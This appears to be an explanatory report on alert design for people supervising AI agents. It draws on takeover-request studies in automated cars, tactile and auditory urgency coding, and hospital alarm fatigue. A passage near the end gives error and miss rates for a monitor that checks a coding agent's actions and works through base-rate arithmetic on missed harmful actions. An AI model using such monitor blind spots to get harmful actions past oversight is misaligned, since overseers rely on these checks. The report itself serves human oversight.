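Drivers braked faster with the tone and vibration together than with either alone, and braking times for the two single warnings did not differ reliably. The call slowed braking from 0.94 to 1.10 seconds on average, with no reliable sign that it made the warnings less useful. This 0.16-second delay was about as large as the 0.17 seconds drivers gained when a vibration accompanied the tone. The combination also led to faster braking in a second experiment with dense traffic.

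The result for the tone might have been different if the drivers had been having a harder conversation, like that of a supervisor negotiating a contract. Biondi and colleagues let their drivers talk about anything they liked, but they cite an experiment by Mohebbi, Gray and Tan in which complex conversation eliminated the benefit of warning sounds.

Adding a second signal to a warning doesn't always make drivers respond faster. *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on tactile cues in automated cars (Pandey, 2021), describes an experiment on lane-departure warnings in which drivers responded faster to a vibrating seat than to a rumble-strip sound or to both together. However, they rated the combination highest for trust and urgency.

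The simulator results probably overstate how much these warnings help on an ordinary road. In Biondi's study, the car ahead slowed eight times in each five-minute drive, so drivers had good reason to expect it to slow. A driver on a real road might need a collision warning once in several months and would usually also see brake lights.

A steering wheel can also push drivers towards the right course instead of just vibrating. In an experiment that Pandey reviews, drivers with 1.4 seconds to react hit 15.2% of obstacles with this help, down from 21.2% without it. But when the system malfunctioned, they hit 64.7%. Drivers can ignore a mistaken vibration, but they have to steer against a mistaken force, and 1.4 seconds is little time to do that.

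### Calling back a driver who is doing something else

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can do something else but must resume control after a takeover request. A Level 4 car can handle more situations by itself, though some designs may still need the driver at times.

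Pandey cites a review in which drivers of automated cars completed more than 2.5 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers. In a separate experiment, drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than manual drivers, even though a sound alerted them to take over. They may have stopped looking for trouble and waited for the sound. A supervisor who relies on flags could likewise stop checking what the agents are doing.

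*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers tended to take over sooner after an audible or tactile request than after a purely visual one, and later when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They also took longer when there was more time between the request and the hazard (the *time budget*), and those longer takeovers were generally better. A slow takeover can therefore mean that the driver used the available time well, and takeover times from experiments with different time budgets are hard to compare.

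*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later meta-analysis focused on touch, combined 19 experiments on response times to takeover requests. Drivers generally responded faster to tactile requests than to visual ones, particularly when they were doing something visually demanding, as multiple resource theory predicts. They often responded faster to signals to the hands than to signals through the seat, although this depended on the circumstances.

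The evidence on combining channels is less settled. The 2026 article reports that multimodal requests can improve on touch alone. But Lan's 2025 thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, also reports a meta-analysis of 19 studies and concludes that touch was better than multimodal feedback. If a revised analysis can reverse the result, the difference in speed is probably small or varies a lot between experiments. A second channel is still useful as a backup in case the driver misses a signal.

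Yun and Yang (2020), in *Multimodal warning design for take-over request in conditionally automated driving*, compared combinations of light, sound and vibration in a simulator. Using all three gave the best results on measures of the drivers' behaviour and bodily responses, but light and sound without vibration did best on measures of the car's movement. Light alone, a basic form of warning in ordinary cars, performed worst overall.

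### A faster takeover can be a rougher one

A driver can take the wheel quickly and then steer badly. *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light, earcon, speech* (Hong and Yang, 2022) measured takeover speed and steering quality in 36 volunteers, using eight combinations of signals. The signals included lights on the pillar beside the windscreen, a short tone or a spoken message, and vibrations in the seat.

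Vibration in the seat made drivers react faster but increased their steering deviation, and both effects were statistically clear. The lights on the pillar also produced faster reactions and larger steering deviation, so the problem isn't limited to touch. This may be because any signal that makes people act sooner gives them less time to see what they should do. The spoken message led to larger steering deviation than the tone, although the effect of each depended on whether the lights were on.

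Greater steering deviation is a reason not to judge a takeover request by reaction time alone, the only outcome in the 2026 meta-analysis. The deviation isn't necessarily dangerous, since a driver avoiding an obstacle has to turn the wheel.

After a takeover request, drivers need much longer to understand the traffic around them than to touch the wheel. Pandey cites research in which they took 7 to 12 seconds to become aware of the situation and up to 20 seconds to estimate the relative speeds of surrounding traffic. A faster warning channel that saves a fraction of a second helps little if the driver then acts without knowing what is in the next lane. In other research that Pandey reviews, drivers took over better when they could set their own pace.

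In *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, 18 distracted drivers found a symbol with speech the easiest request to take over driving to understand, but difficult to notice. Vibration with speech alerted them fastest, but they disliked it. Combining vibration, light and speech generally improved both their performance and their experience.

The office equivalent of rough steering would be for a supervisor to feel a buzz, open the payment and click "approve" before comparing the bank details. An agent that measured only how quickly supervisors responded would count this as a success.

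### Why a still pattern can beat a moving one

A seat with several motors can show direction in two ways. In a *static* pattern, the motors on one side vibrate. In a *dynamic* pattern, the motors switch on in sequence, so the vibration seems to sweep across the seat. The sweep may seem the more natural way to tell someone to move left.

*Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat* (Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter, 2017) tested both types of request with 18 people in a simulator. According to Pandey, drivers moved their eyes and heads, touched the wheel and began steering sooner with static patterns.

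Timing is a likely reason. A static pattern gives the direction as soon as it starts, but a driver has to feel at least two parts of a sweep in sequence to know which way it is going. If the motors switch on 0.2 seconds apart, the driver can't know the direction for the first 0.2 seconds and may wait for more of the sweep to be sure. A sweep can also be ambiguous when there is more than one hazard. In pilot tests for *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of remote hazard monitoring, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several.

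Moving patterns can work well when the driver doesn't have to decode them. *A comparison of different informative vibrotactile forward collision warnings* (Gray, Ho and Spence, 2014) cites research in which signals that seemed to move across the body or come closer led to faster braking. In those experiments, the right response was always to brake. In a takeover, the driver may have to choose between left and right, and waiting for the pattern to finish delays that choice.

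Even a static buzz on the left could mean "danger on the left" or "steer left". Pandey describes an experiment with vibrations on the upper arms in which the better meaning depended on the time available. Drivers warned early did better when the vibration was on the side opposite to the correct response, while drivers warned late did better when it was on the same side. Drivers with enough time can locate the danger and decide what to do, but those without it may turn towards the buzz. A supervisor with two minutes has enough time to treat a buzz on the left as a cue to look left.

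### Warning in two stages

A two-stage warning consists of an early alert that a takeover is likely and a later request to take over. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which two-stage warnings improved drivers' awareness of the situation and reduced their stress compared with a single alert.

Two-stage warnings probably help by giving the driver time to prepare between the stages. If a driver needs about 10 seconds to understand the traffic and the only request comes 7 seconds before a lane closes, the driver has to act before understanding the situation. A notice 30 seconds ahead would let the driver finish a sentence, put the phone away and look around. The second signal then only has to prompt an action the driver has already prepared.

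*Graded alerts* get stronger as a threat grows. In an experiment that Pandey reviews, drivers trusted them more than alerts that began only when danger passed a set limit. Graded alerts are related to two-stage warnings, but they signal the current danger, while the first stage of a two-stage warning can signal a need that hasn't arisen yet.

A two-stage warning also interrupts the driver twice, and the first interruption will sometimes be unnecessary because the lane may reopen before the car gets there. Drivers who have often prepared for nothing may start to ignore the early notice, so it is most useful when a system can predict with some confidence that it will need a person. The payments agent could give early notice of a scheduled approval, but not of the changed bank details, which it had just discovered.

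### Telling drivers what lies ahead

Pandey's own experiments tested a more ambitious use of touch than requesting a takeover. Participants felt vibrations that indicated what was ahead while they continued with another task. The vibrations came from two small motors about 11 centimetres apart on the upper arm.

The first experiment tested whether people could tell the cues apart. Fourteen students had 10 minutes to learn seven patterns, then identified each one while playing Fruit Ninja, a phone game about slicing fruit with a finger. The table gives the results for the smaller of two devices, the one Pandey chose for the main experiment.

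| Cue | What it felt like | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | A half-second buzz on one motor, then on the other | 93% |
| Heartbeat | Repeated double beats on one motor, then on the other | 93% |
| Ping Pong | Short pulses alternating between the motors | 93% |
| Oncoming | A buzz that grew stronger on one motor, then a short one on the other | 86% |
| Jackhammer | A rapid, broken buzz on both motors together | 64% |
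| Bunny Hop | Four short pulses on one motor, then four on the other | 64% |
| Passing By | A longer vibration on one motor that rose and faded | 64% |

With only 14 participants, each mistake changes a score by about seven percentage points, so small differences mean little. Pandey dropped Jackhammer and Passing By, which had the lowest scores across the two devices. Participants recognised the other five about 86% of the time with the smaller device.

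People sometimes confused Bunny Hop with Ping Pong, which used the same kind of pulse in a different order. *Vibrotactile displays*, a survey of tactile signals for automated cars, reports a consensus that location and timing carry information better than strength or frequency. These two cues differed only in those respects, so relying on location and timing doesn't guarantee that people can tell two signals apart. Pandey notes that the cues had seemed very different to the pilot testers, most of whom had substantial experience in touch research.

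In the main experiment, 134 students played the game during a simulated Level 4 drive. The route included an accident, a traffic jam, construction work, an animal and a closure, in varying order. Half the students felt a cue 25 seconds before each event. The drive stopped before each event, and the students answered questions about the road either then or after the whole drive.

The questions measured *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The students with cues identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for those without. They also looked up at the road less often, an average of 36 times in 16 minutes of driving compared with 134. The cues had no reliable effect on game scores, and the students who received them did not find the vibrations disruptive.

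The cues reliably improved awareness in 5 of 15 comparisons across its three levels: perception of the accident and the traffic jam, understanding of the traffic jam and the animal, and prediction for the closed road. Pandey attributes some of the gaps to the small number of answers to each question. The cues did not reliably help people identify the construction work, probably because its cue was Bunny Hop.

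The experiment is good evidence that people can receive simple information through the skin while doing a visual task, but weaker evidence that the participants were ready to drive. Nobody had to take over, and a student who recognised the cue for a traffic jam could answer some of the questions without having seen the road. A driver who looks up a quarter as often might also be less likely to notice a danger that the system has missed, which the experiment did not test because every event had a cue.

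With recognition scores like these, a supervisor could think a vibration signaling a changed bank account meant a finished report, so the vibration would still need an accompanying written message.

### Do drivers accept vibrating warnings?

Drivers are divided about tactile warnings, even when they respond to them quickly. In Scott and Gray's experiment, six of the 16 drivers liked the vibrating belt least, calling it annoying, distracting or stressful, while about a third liked it best. Some particularly disliked feeling it on their stomach. Scott and Gray acknowledge that drivers may have braked quickly just to stop the buzzing, so annoyance may partly explain why the belt worked.

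Vibration through a seat seems easier to accept than warning sounds or a worn device. In studies that Pandey reviews, drivers found seat vibrations less annoying than sounds as warnings of collisions and lane departures. Some people who wore Pandey's armband said they would rather not put on a separate device. An office chair could provide the same signal, but only while the supervisor is sitting in it.

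The best evidence on whether people will put up with a warning for years comes from cars in everyday use, since ratings after an hour in a simulator don't show this. In 2016, researchers from the University of Michigan and General Motors reported on nearly 2,000 GM cars, some of which warned drivers with beeps and others by vibrating the driver's seat. Drivers often switched off the lane-departure warnings, but they left the vibrating ones on more of the time. The two kinds of warning mostly came on different models, so differences between the cars or their owners may explain part of the result.

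One plausible reason for the preference is privacy. When a warning beeps, everyone in the car learns that the driver has made a mistake, whereas only the driver feels the seat vibrate. Colleagues in an open-plan office would likewise hear an agent's chimes, so a supervisor might silence them for the colleagues' sake and then miss an urgent flag.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while the driver does something else. Under the version adopted in 2020, a takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a haptic signal or both. Within four seconds, the request must intensify and, unless the car is stationary, include a haptic signal. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request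 began.

The regulation goes further than the US cockpit rule, which permits tactile alerts but doesn't require them. A driver watching a film with headphones on could miss both a light and a chime, so requiring a tactile alert makes sense. The ten-second minimum is harder to judge, because drivers seem to need 7 to 12 seconds to become aware of the situation. A driver who responds near the end of the ten seconds may take control before understanding the traffic.

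The European Union is a party to the agreement behind the UN regulation and accepts approvals under it. The United States is not a party, and when the UN adopted the regulation, no US federal safety standard specified how a car should signal its driver to take over.

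## How can a signal show how urgent it is?

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a takeover request has to intensify if the driver doesn't respond, so the signal shows that time is running out. An ordinary notification ping sounds the same however urgent the message is. If the payments agent and the report agent use the same ping, the supervisor has to leave the contract and open the message to find out whether it's urgent.

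About 90% of the alerts in the Aegis exercise were only informational. If a supervisor's flags had the same mix and all used the same ping, a supervisor who checked every flag would leave the contract about ten times to find one that needed action. If they waited until the end of the call to check any, they would miss the chance to stop the payment. Ho, Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Supporting Timesharing and Interruption Management Through Multimodal Information Presentation*, criticise alarm and communication systems that signal only that something may need attention.

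The researcher David Woods used the term *preattentive reference* for judging an interruption without first turning attention to it. This requires a signal that carries some information about the waiting task, in a form the person can take in while continuing to work.

### Knowing what is waiting

In *Not Now!*, Ho, Nikolic and colleagues (2004) tested the first requirement with 48 students. As in the 2001 experiment, the students directed simulated air traffic and counted flashes, beeps or vibrations. An urgent count began as soon as the student acknowledged the red box announcing it, while a routine count could wait up to two minutes. One group learned only that a count was waiting. A second group could click to see a routine count's channel, its priority and the time left to start it. A third group saw these details automatically.

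| | No details | Details on request | Automatic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 91.9% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Late or missed handovers of aircraft to the next controller | 38 | 22 | 15 |
| Aircraft too close together | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Off-course aircraft noticed | 89% | 81% | 94% |

Students who saw the details automatically did better on the ongoing task and about as well on the counts. Only the difference between 38 and 15 handovers was statistically reliable. The delays in starting routine counts match the 2001 results exactly, so two of the groups are probably the same 32 students, which would mean the study is not an independent repetition.

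The details affected when students chose to do the counts. At the busiest times, they waited an average of 37.7 seconds before starting a visual count, compared with 22 seconds overall. This was sensible because, in the 2001 paper, Ho and colleagues report that students who did routine counts while directing traffic got only 27% of the visual ones right, compared with 57% of the felt ones and 78% of the heard ones. They got 95% right when they did the counts separately. Students without the details couldn't plan this way because they didn't learn the channel until the count began.

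Both the group that could request details and the group that couldn't were able to delay routine counts, but only the first did better on them than on urgent ones. It got 96% of routine counts right and 85% of urgent ones, for which it had no details. (The paper's text reverses these two figures, which contradicts its own conclusion.) A "remind me later" button may therefore do little for a supervisor who doesn't know what they are postponing.

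Students wanted the details. Those who had to ask for them did so within two seconds of noticing the box 61% of the time. But the details were text on the screen, so students had to look away from the traffic to read them.

### A code that people can feel

Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, put the details into the signal itself. Thirty engineering students played a controller supervising a space shuttle's water system. Their ongoing task was to check sums. A new sum appeared every ten seconds, one part at a time, and they clicked to show whether its answer was correct. During half of the sums, a signal indicated that the water system needed attention. Students who switched to that task could not see the sum while they opened a valve and waited 5 or 10 seconds for a tank to fill.

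Each student tried three kinds of signal. One was a vibration on the index, middle or ring finger of a glove. Another was a flash from one of three green circles just above the sum. The third, a standard icon, was an exclamation mark over a small clock, which showed only that a task was waiting. The vibrations and flashes shared a code with 18 combinations:

| Feature of the signal | What it meant | Values | Read correctly |
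|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Which part of the water system | Left, middle or right | 95.1% |
| Pulse rate | Importance | About 1, 5 or 15 pulses a second | 88.2% |
| Length | How long the task would take | About 3 or 6 seconds | 83.1% |

Students detected 99.2% of the vibrations, 99.2% of the flashes and 83.3% of the exclamation marks. Their instructions were to switch at once for high-importance tasks, never for low-importance ones, and to use their own judgement for medium ones. When they read the importance correctly, they switched for 93.1% of high-importance tasks, 46.9% of medium ones and 1.3% of low ones. A chart in the same paper shows 92.1%, 49.7% and 6.9%, with no explanation for the difference. The students could therefore decide whether a task justified leaving their work before they left it, which a uniform ping prevents.

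The switching rates exclude signals that students misread. If the students read all three levels of importance equally well, they understood and acted on about 82% of the high-importance signals (0.882 × 0.931). An agent shouldn't assume that a supervisor who felt an urgent buzz recognised it as urgent.

The expected length of the water task did not affect whether students switched. Hameed and colleagues suggest that students were unsure they had read the signal correctly or didn't realise how much they would lose by being away longer. The signal also indicated the task's length late, because a three-second vibration and a six-second one feel identical for the first three seconds.

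Vibrations had little effect on the arithmetic. Students got 95.8% of sums right when they felt a vibration and 96.9% when they didn't, which is not a reliable difference. With the flashing circles, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 93.8%, which is a reliable difference. However, overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two sessions, so this is weak evidence that the vibrations disturbed students less than the circles did.

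Detection rates would probably be lower in an office. The students rested their hands on a table with almost no other vibration to mask the signal, and kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. Signals accompanied half of the sums, and the students reported on a questionnaire after every sum whether there had been one, so they were always expecting them. The comparison with the exclamation mark is also uneven, because the mark was less conspicuous than the circles. The experiment shows that people can read such a code during demanding work, but not that adding information makes a signal easier to notice.

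### How much can a buzz convey?

The students read the whole code correctly only 70.7% of the time, although they read even the hardest feature correctly 83.1% of the time. Multiplying the three separate accuracies gives almost the same result:

0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831 = 0.697, or about 70%

Every extra feature in a signal adds another chance of error. If people read each feature correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake about one feature is unrelated to mistakes about the others, they will read a two-feature signal correctly 81% of the time, a three-feature signal 73% of the time and a four-feature signal 66% of the time.

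A designer should encode in the signal only what the supervisor needs to know before looking, which for most flags is how urgent they are. The agent's name and the likely length of the task can go in the written message. Hameed and colleagues suggest playing a reference signal so that people can compare two pulse rates instead of judging one from memory.

Pulse rate also suits urgency because the most urgent signal is the quickest to recognise. At 15 pulses a second, the supervisor feels three or four pulses in the first quarter of a second, whereas at one pulse a second, they wait a full second after the first pulse for the next one.

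Researchers often measure the capacity of a code in *bits*. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and *n* bits are enough to distinguish 2ⁿ signals without error. *Learning Vibes*, a study of how much a single wrist-worn motor can communicate, summarises earlier measurements:

| Where and how | Capacity in bits | Equivalent number of signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip, one feature varied | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
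| Fingertip, three features varied | 4 to 5 | 16 to 32 |
| Forearm, three features varied | 2.41 | About 5 |

The forearm is the closest of these to a wristband, so a reasonable first estimate is that a supervisor could tell about five signals apart there. Varying the location of the vibration doesn't offer much more. Chen's *Information transfer of tactile signals on mobile devices* reports that people could identify up to four vibrating points near the wrist. Reading all 18 of Hameed's combinations without error would take 4.2 bits.

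With training, people can learn to identify a larger set of signals. *Learning to Feel Words* describes one study in which 12 people learned to identify nine vibration patterns with nearly 80% accuracy in 45 minutes. In another, 24 people used a device that varied both the place and timing of its signals. After practising with flashcards for 30 minutes, they identified letters with 85.9% accuracy and digits with 88.6%. But a supervisor who receives an urgent flag once a month gets little practice with its signal, so that signal needs to be easy to remember.

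### Matching the signal to the situation

People also react to signals whose code they haven't learned. Rapid, high-pitched beeping seems urgent even to someone who has never heard it before. *Urgency mapping* uses this reaction by assigning signals that seem more urgent to situations that are more urgent. In *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy describe this principle as well established.

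To do this precisely, a designer has to know how much a change in the sound changes its perceived urgency. Stevens's power law, a general rule about sensation, relates the two:

perceived urgency = *k* × (physical value)ᵐ

Here *k* depends only on the units, while the exponent *m* shows how strongly a feature affects urgency. Suppose *m* were 1 for the speed of a sound and 0.5 for its pitch. Doubling the speed would then double the urgency, but the designer would have to quadruple the pitch to get the same effect.

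Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis, in *Improving auditory warning design*, measured how urgent a sound seems as its speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity change. Inharmonicity gives a sound a rough, untuned quality. For three of these properties, they calculated changes that should raise urgency by equal amounts. They then combined the changes in new sounds and predicted how listeners would rank their urgency. The actual ranking was very close to the prediction. In another paper with the same main title, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis found that rhythm, melody and the way a sound rises and fades also had consistent effects on urgency.

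*Urgency Coding Validations* (Lewis, Eisert and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives limits within which people tend to interpret a signal as an alarm. The limits for sound come from earlier laboratory work, which the researchers then tested in simulators and on the road. The limits for vibration are based on how people sorted 27 patterns felt on the wrist.

| Feature | Sound | Vibration on the wrist |
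|---|---|---|
| Length of each burst | 0.2 seconds or less | 0.2 seconds or less |
| Gap between bursts | 0.015 to 0.125 seconds | 0.15 seconds or less |
| Base pitch | 1,000 to 2,500 hertz | – |
| Overtones | At least three components | – |
| Share of the time at full strength | At least 70% | – |
| Number of bursts | – | 10 or fewer |
| Total length | – | 1 second or less |

In the road test, 60 people drove at about 60 miles per hour and classified 17 sounds and nine seat vibrations as alarms, notices about the state of the car, or social notifications such as emails. When a sound met the main criteria, 84% to 98% of drivers called it an alarm. They classified most alarm sounds 0.4 to 0.6 seconds faster than other sounds. One carmaker's real collision warning had a base pitch of only about 400 hertz, and drivers took longer to classify it than any other sound.

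All the sounds were equally loud, so a signal doesn't have to be loud to seem urgent. This is useful in an open-plan office.

The drivers felt at least 90% of the seat vibrations, even with music playing, but no more than 20% of drivers took any given pattern for an alarm. Their most common answer for every pattern was a social notification. People may be used to phones vibrating for messages. The seat motors also always ran at full strength and the same frequency, so the patterns differed only in their timing.

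In the laboratory, by contrast, nearly 80% of people classed a wrist vibration as an alarm if it met all the criteria. Participants could take as long as they liked and had only vibrations to compare. Lewis and colleagues also warn that they tested these criteria on the same data they had used to derive them.

Other studies suggest that people can distinguish degrees of urgency by touch. In *Equating Perceived Urgency Across Auditory, Visual, and Tactile Signals* (2012), people gave low, medium and high urgency ratings to signals in all three channels. *Evaluating Informative Auditory and Tactile Cues for In-Vehicle Information Systems* (2010) tested sounds and vibrations with four levels of priority, and people learned both quickly. They identified the vibrations more accurately, and the vibrations interfered less with their driving. However, they responded faster to the sounds and found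 them more comfortable.

The people in that study and in Hameed's learned what the vibrations meant, while Lewis's drivers had to guess. A new supervisor might also mistake an urgent buzz for a text message. A few minutes of practice with the wristband would probably help more than a stronger motor.

Signals should have only a few levels of urgency. In another project for NHTSA, people's ratings of driving situations fell into three groups: high threat, caution and no urgency. These resemble the three grades of cockpit alert. *An evaluation of the urgency, similarity, and identification of aural alerts* proposes cockpit alerts in which rhythm and melody identify one of four functions and tempo shows one of three levels of urgency. An office version could use one rhythm for all agents and change only the tempo, since people miss more sounds when listening for several different ones.

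### Urgent or merely annoying?

Features that make a sound seem urgent can also make it annoying. Marshall, Lee and Austria, in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, asked people to rate sounds for urgency, annoyance and how well they suited different driving situations. In highly urgent situations, a sound's perceived urgency was closely related to how appropriate people found it, while annoyance mattered more in situations of low urgency. The researchers conclude that annoyance may deserve as much attention as urgency, particularly in systems that often raise minor matters.

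Most flags from AI agents are likely to be minor, so a designer should choose the routine signal mainly for how little it annoys people. Marshall and colleagues found that features of a sound affect urgency and annoyance to different degrees, so it may be possible to make the urgent signal sound more urgent without a matching increase in annoyance.

Annoyance may also increase workload. In *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, Wiese and Lee found a strong link between how annoying drivers found the alerts and their perceived workload. The effect could also run the other way, because busy people may be more easily annoyed.

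The same approach can convey other things about a flag, such as how likely it is to be true.

### Tones, recognisable sounds and speech

A sound can also convey what has happened. An *earcon* is an abstract sound whose meaning people have to learn, such as three rising notes for a finished job. An *auditory icon* is a recognisable sound connected with the event, such as the clink of coins for a payment. Speech states the message directly, and a *spearcon* is a spoken phrase compressed to play much faster.

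*Auditory Icons, Earcons, Spearcons, and Speech* (Nees and Liebman, 2023) combined studies that compared these four kinds of sound. People understood speech and spearcons more accurately than auditory icons and responded to them faster. Auditory icons did better than earcons, which people also rated lowest. The four kinds differed little in workload or in how much they interfered with another task.

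The results varied widely between studies, and Nees and Liebman could not directly address some common concerns about speech. Despite the similar interference, speech is a concern for users who are often on calls, because pilots made most errors when a voice interrupted a recording they were listening to. Speech also takes time, about two seconds for "Supplier's bank details changed," while a rapid tone can convey urgency almost at once.

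| | Abstract tone | Recognisable sound | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest, with spearcons |
| Learning | People must learn each meaning | Little, if the connection is obvious | None for someone who knows the language |
| Messages nobody planned for | Cannot convey them | Cannot convey them | Can convey them |
| What others in earshot learn | That something has happened | Possibly the subject | The whole message |

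Schalkwijk (2017), in a master's thesis on alarm sounds, describes a similar trade-off. Speech and recognisable sounds are easier to learn than abstract sounds but less suitable as alarms. This supports using a tone for the alert and words for the message.

AI agents especially need words because their questions are often new. A designer can create a sound for "payment needs approval", but not for every question an agent might ask about a contract or a customer's record. An agent could speak those questions, but text would convey them just as well and wouldn't interfere with a call the supervisor is on.

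Privacy is another reason to prefer text for the message. If the person on the call were impersonating the supplier, a spoken warning about the bank details could alert them that someone had noticed the change.

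## What happens when alerts are frequent or mostly false?

A supervisor who has learned that most alerts are false may ignore even a clear and urgent one. Even an accurate monitoring system can raise far more false alerts than real ones, because the harmful actions it looks for are rare.

### Why an accurate monitor raises mostly false flags

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

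| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are real, or 1.9%, so the supervisor would have to check about 54 flags to find one harmful action. The share is this low because harmful actions are rare, which is called a low *base rate*. Even a monitor that caught every harmful action would raise the share only to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless action in 1,000. The share shrinks further as agents become safer. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, just 0.2% of the same monitor's flags would be real.

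Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real monitor that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check reviews what the filter flagged. On its own, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check cut false flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only 52 dangerous actions.

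If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the second check would raise the share of flags that are real from 1.1% to 17%. Per 100,000 actions, the number of flags would fall from about 8,600 to 480, but the monitor would miss about 10 more harmful actions. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much damage those 10 actions would do.

### Complying with alerts and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alerting system. *Compliance* is acting when there is an alert, and *reliance* is taking no precautions when there isn't one. In Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A supervisor who has felt 50 pointless buzzes may ignore the next one. A supervisor who discovers that the payments agent paid a fraudster without sending an alert may start checking its log every few minutes, which takes time away from the contract.

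*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews conflicting evidence on whether compliance and reliance are separate habits. Some experiments found that false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. But in 2007, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both, perhaps because people lost trust in the whole system.

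The *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* experiments put students in the role of a tank gunner. The students looked for enemy soldiers around their vehicle while also operating a robot and answering spoken questions. A belt with eight motors and a diagram on the screen showed the direction of each suspected enemy. In one experiment, 24 students used a system that was right 60% of the time. It was prone to false alarms for half of the students and to misses for the rest.

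| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy present, alert | 10 | 2 |
| Enemy present, no alert | 0 | 8 |
| No enemy, alert | 8 | 0 |
| No enemy, no alert | 2 | 10 |

The two groups did not differ reliably in how many enemies they found. The effect of each kind of error depended on how well the students said they could control their attention. Students who reported good control behaved much as Meyer's account predicts. They disregarded some alerts when the system was prone to false alarms and searched for themselves when it was prone to misses. Students who reported poor control followed the alerts in both cases, so they did well when the system never missed an enemy and badly when it missed most of them.

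These differences are tentative because splitting 24 people by system and by attention leaves about six in each group. Students with good and poor attentional control reported similar trust in the system but used it differently. Supervisors' stated trust in an agent's flags may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do.

Even reliable alerts can make supervisors miss problems the alerts don't cover. In an earlier experiment, perfect cues helped 20 students find enemies and work better with the robot. But the students also had to report civilians, which the system didn't cue. They spotted 45% of the civilians without the system and 28% with it. A supervisor with a good fraud monitor might likewise overlook honest payments made for the wrong amount.

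The same report cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that alerts correct less than about 70% of the time were worse than no alerts. That threshold is hard to apply to rare events, because the monitor in the first example is right about 95% of actions, yet 98% of its flags are false.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who hear many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, become less responsive to them. This is called *alarm fatigue*, and nurses have dealt with it for decades.

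For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off a false alarm.

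Many true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. An agent's alert can also be true but unnecessary, for example if the agent reports a lost connection and restores it ten seconds later.

Alarm fatigue can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

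Still, nurses do prioritize critical alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports on a study of 38 nurses filmed at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were critical. The median response time for all alarms was about 10 minutes, but nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average. They were slower at the end of the working day.

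Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch unit for newborn babies in private rooms, where critical alarms went to devices that the nurses carried. Nurses who were outside a baby's room when a critical alarm went off entered it within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

That figure overstates how much nurses neglected alarms. The most common alarm, for low blood oxygen, typically lasted 10 seconds, so it had often stopped before a nurse could arrive. Nurses said they looked at the device at once and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go. The odds that they went rose by about 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Some of the unanswered alarms were therefore what Latorella calls intentional dismissals, not signs of fatigue.

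A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many of these brief alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay also postpones real alarms, so it would suit an agent that has lost a connection better than one that has two minutes to stop a payment.

### Likelihood alarms

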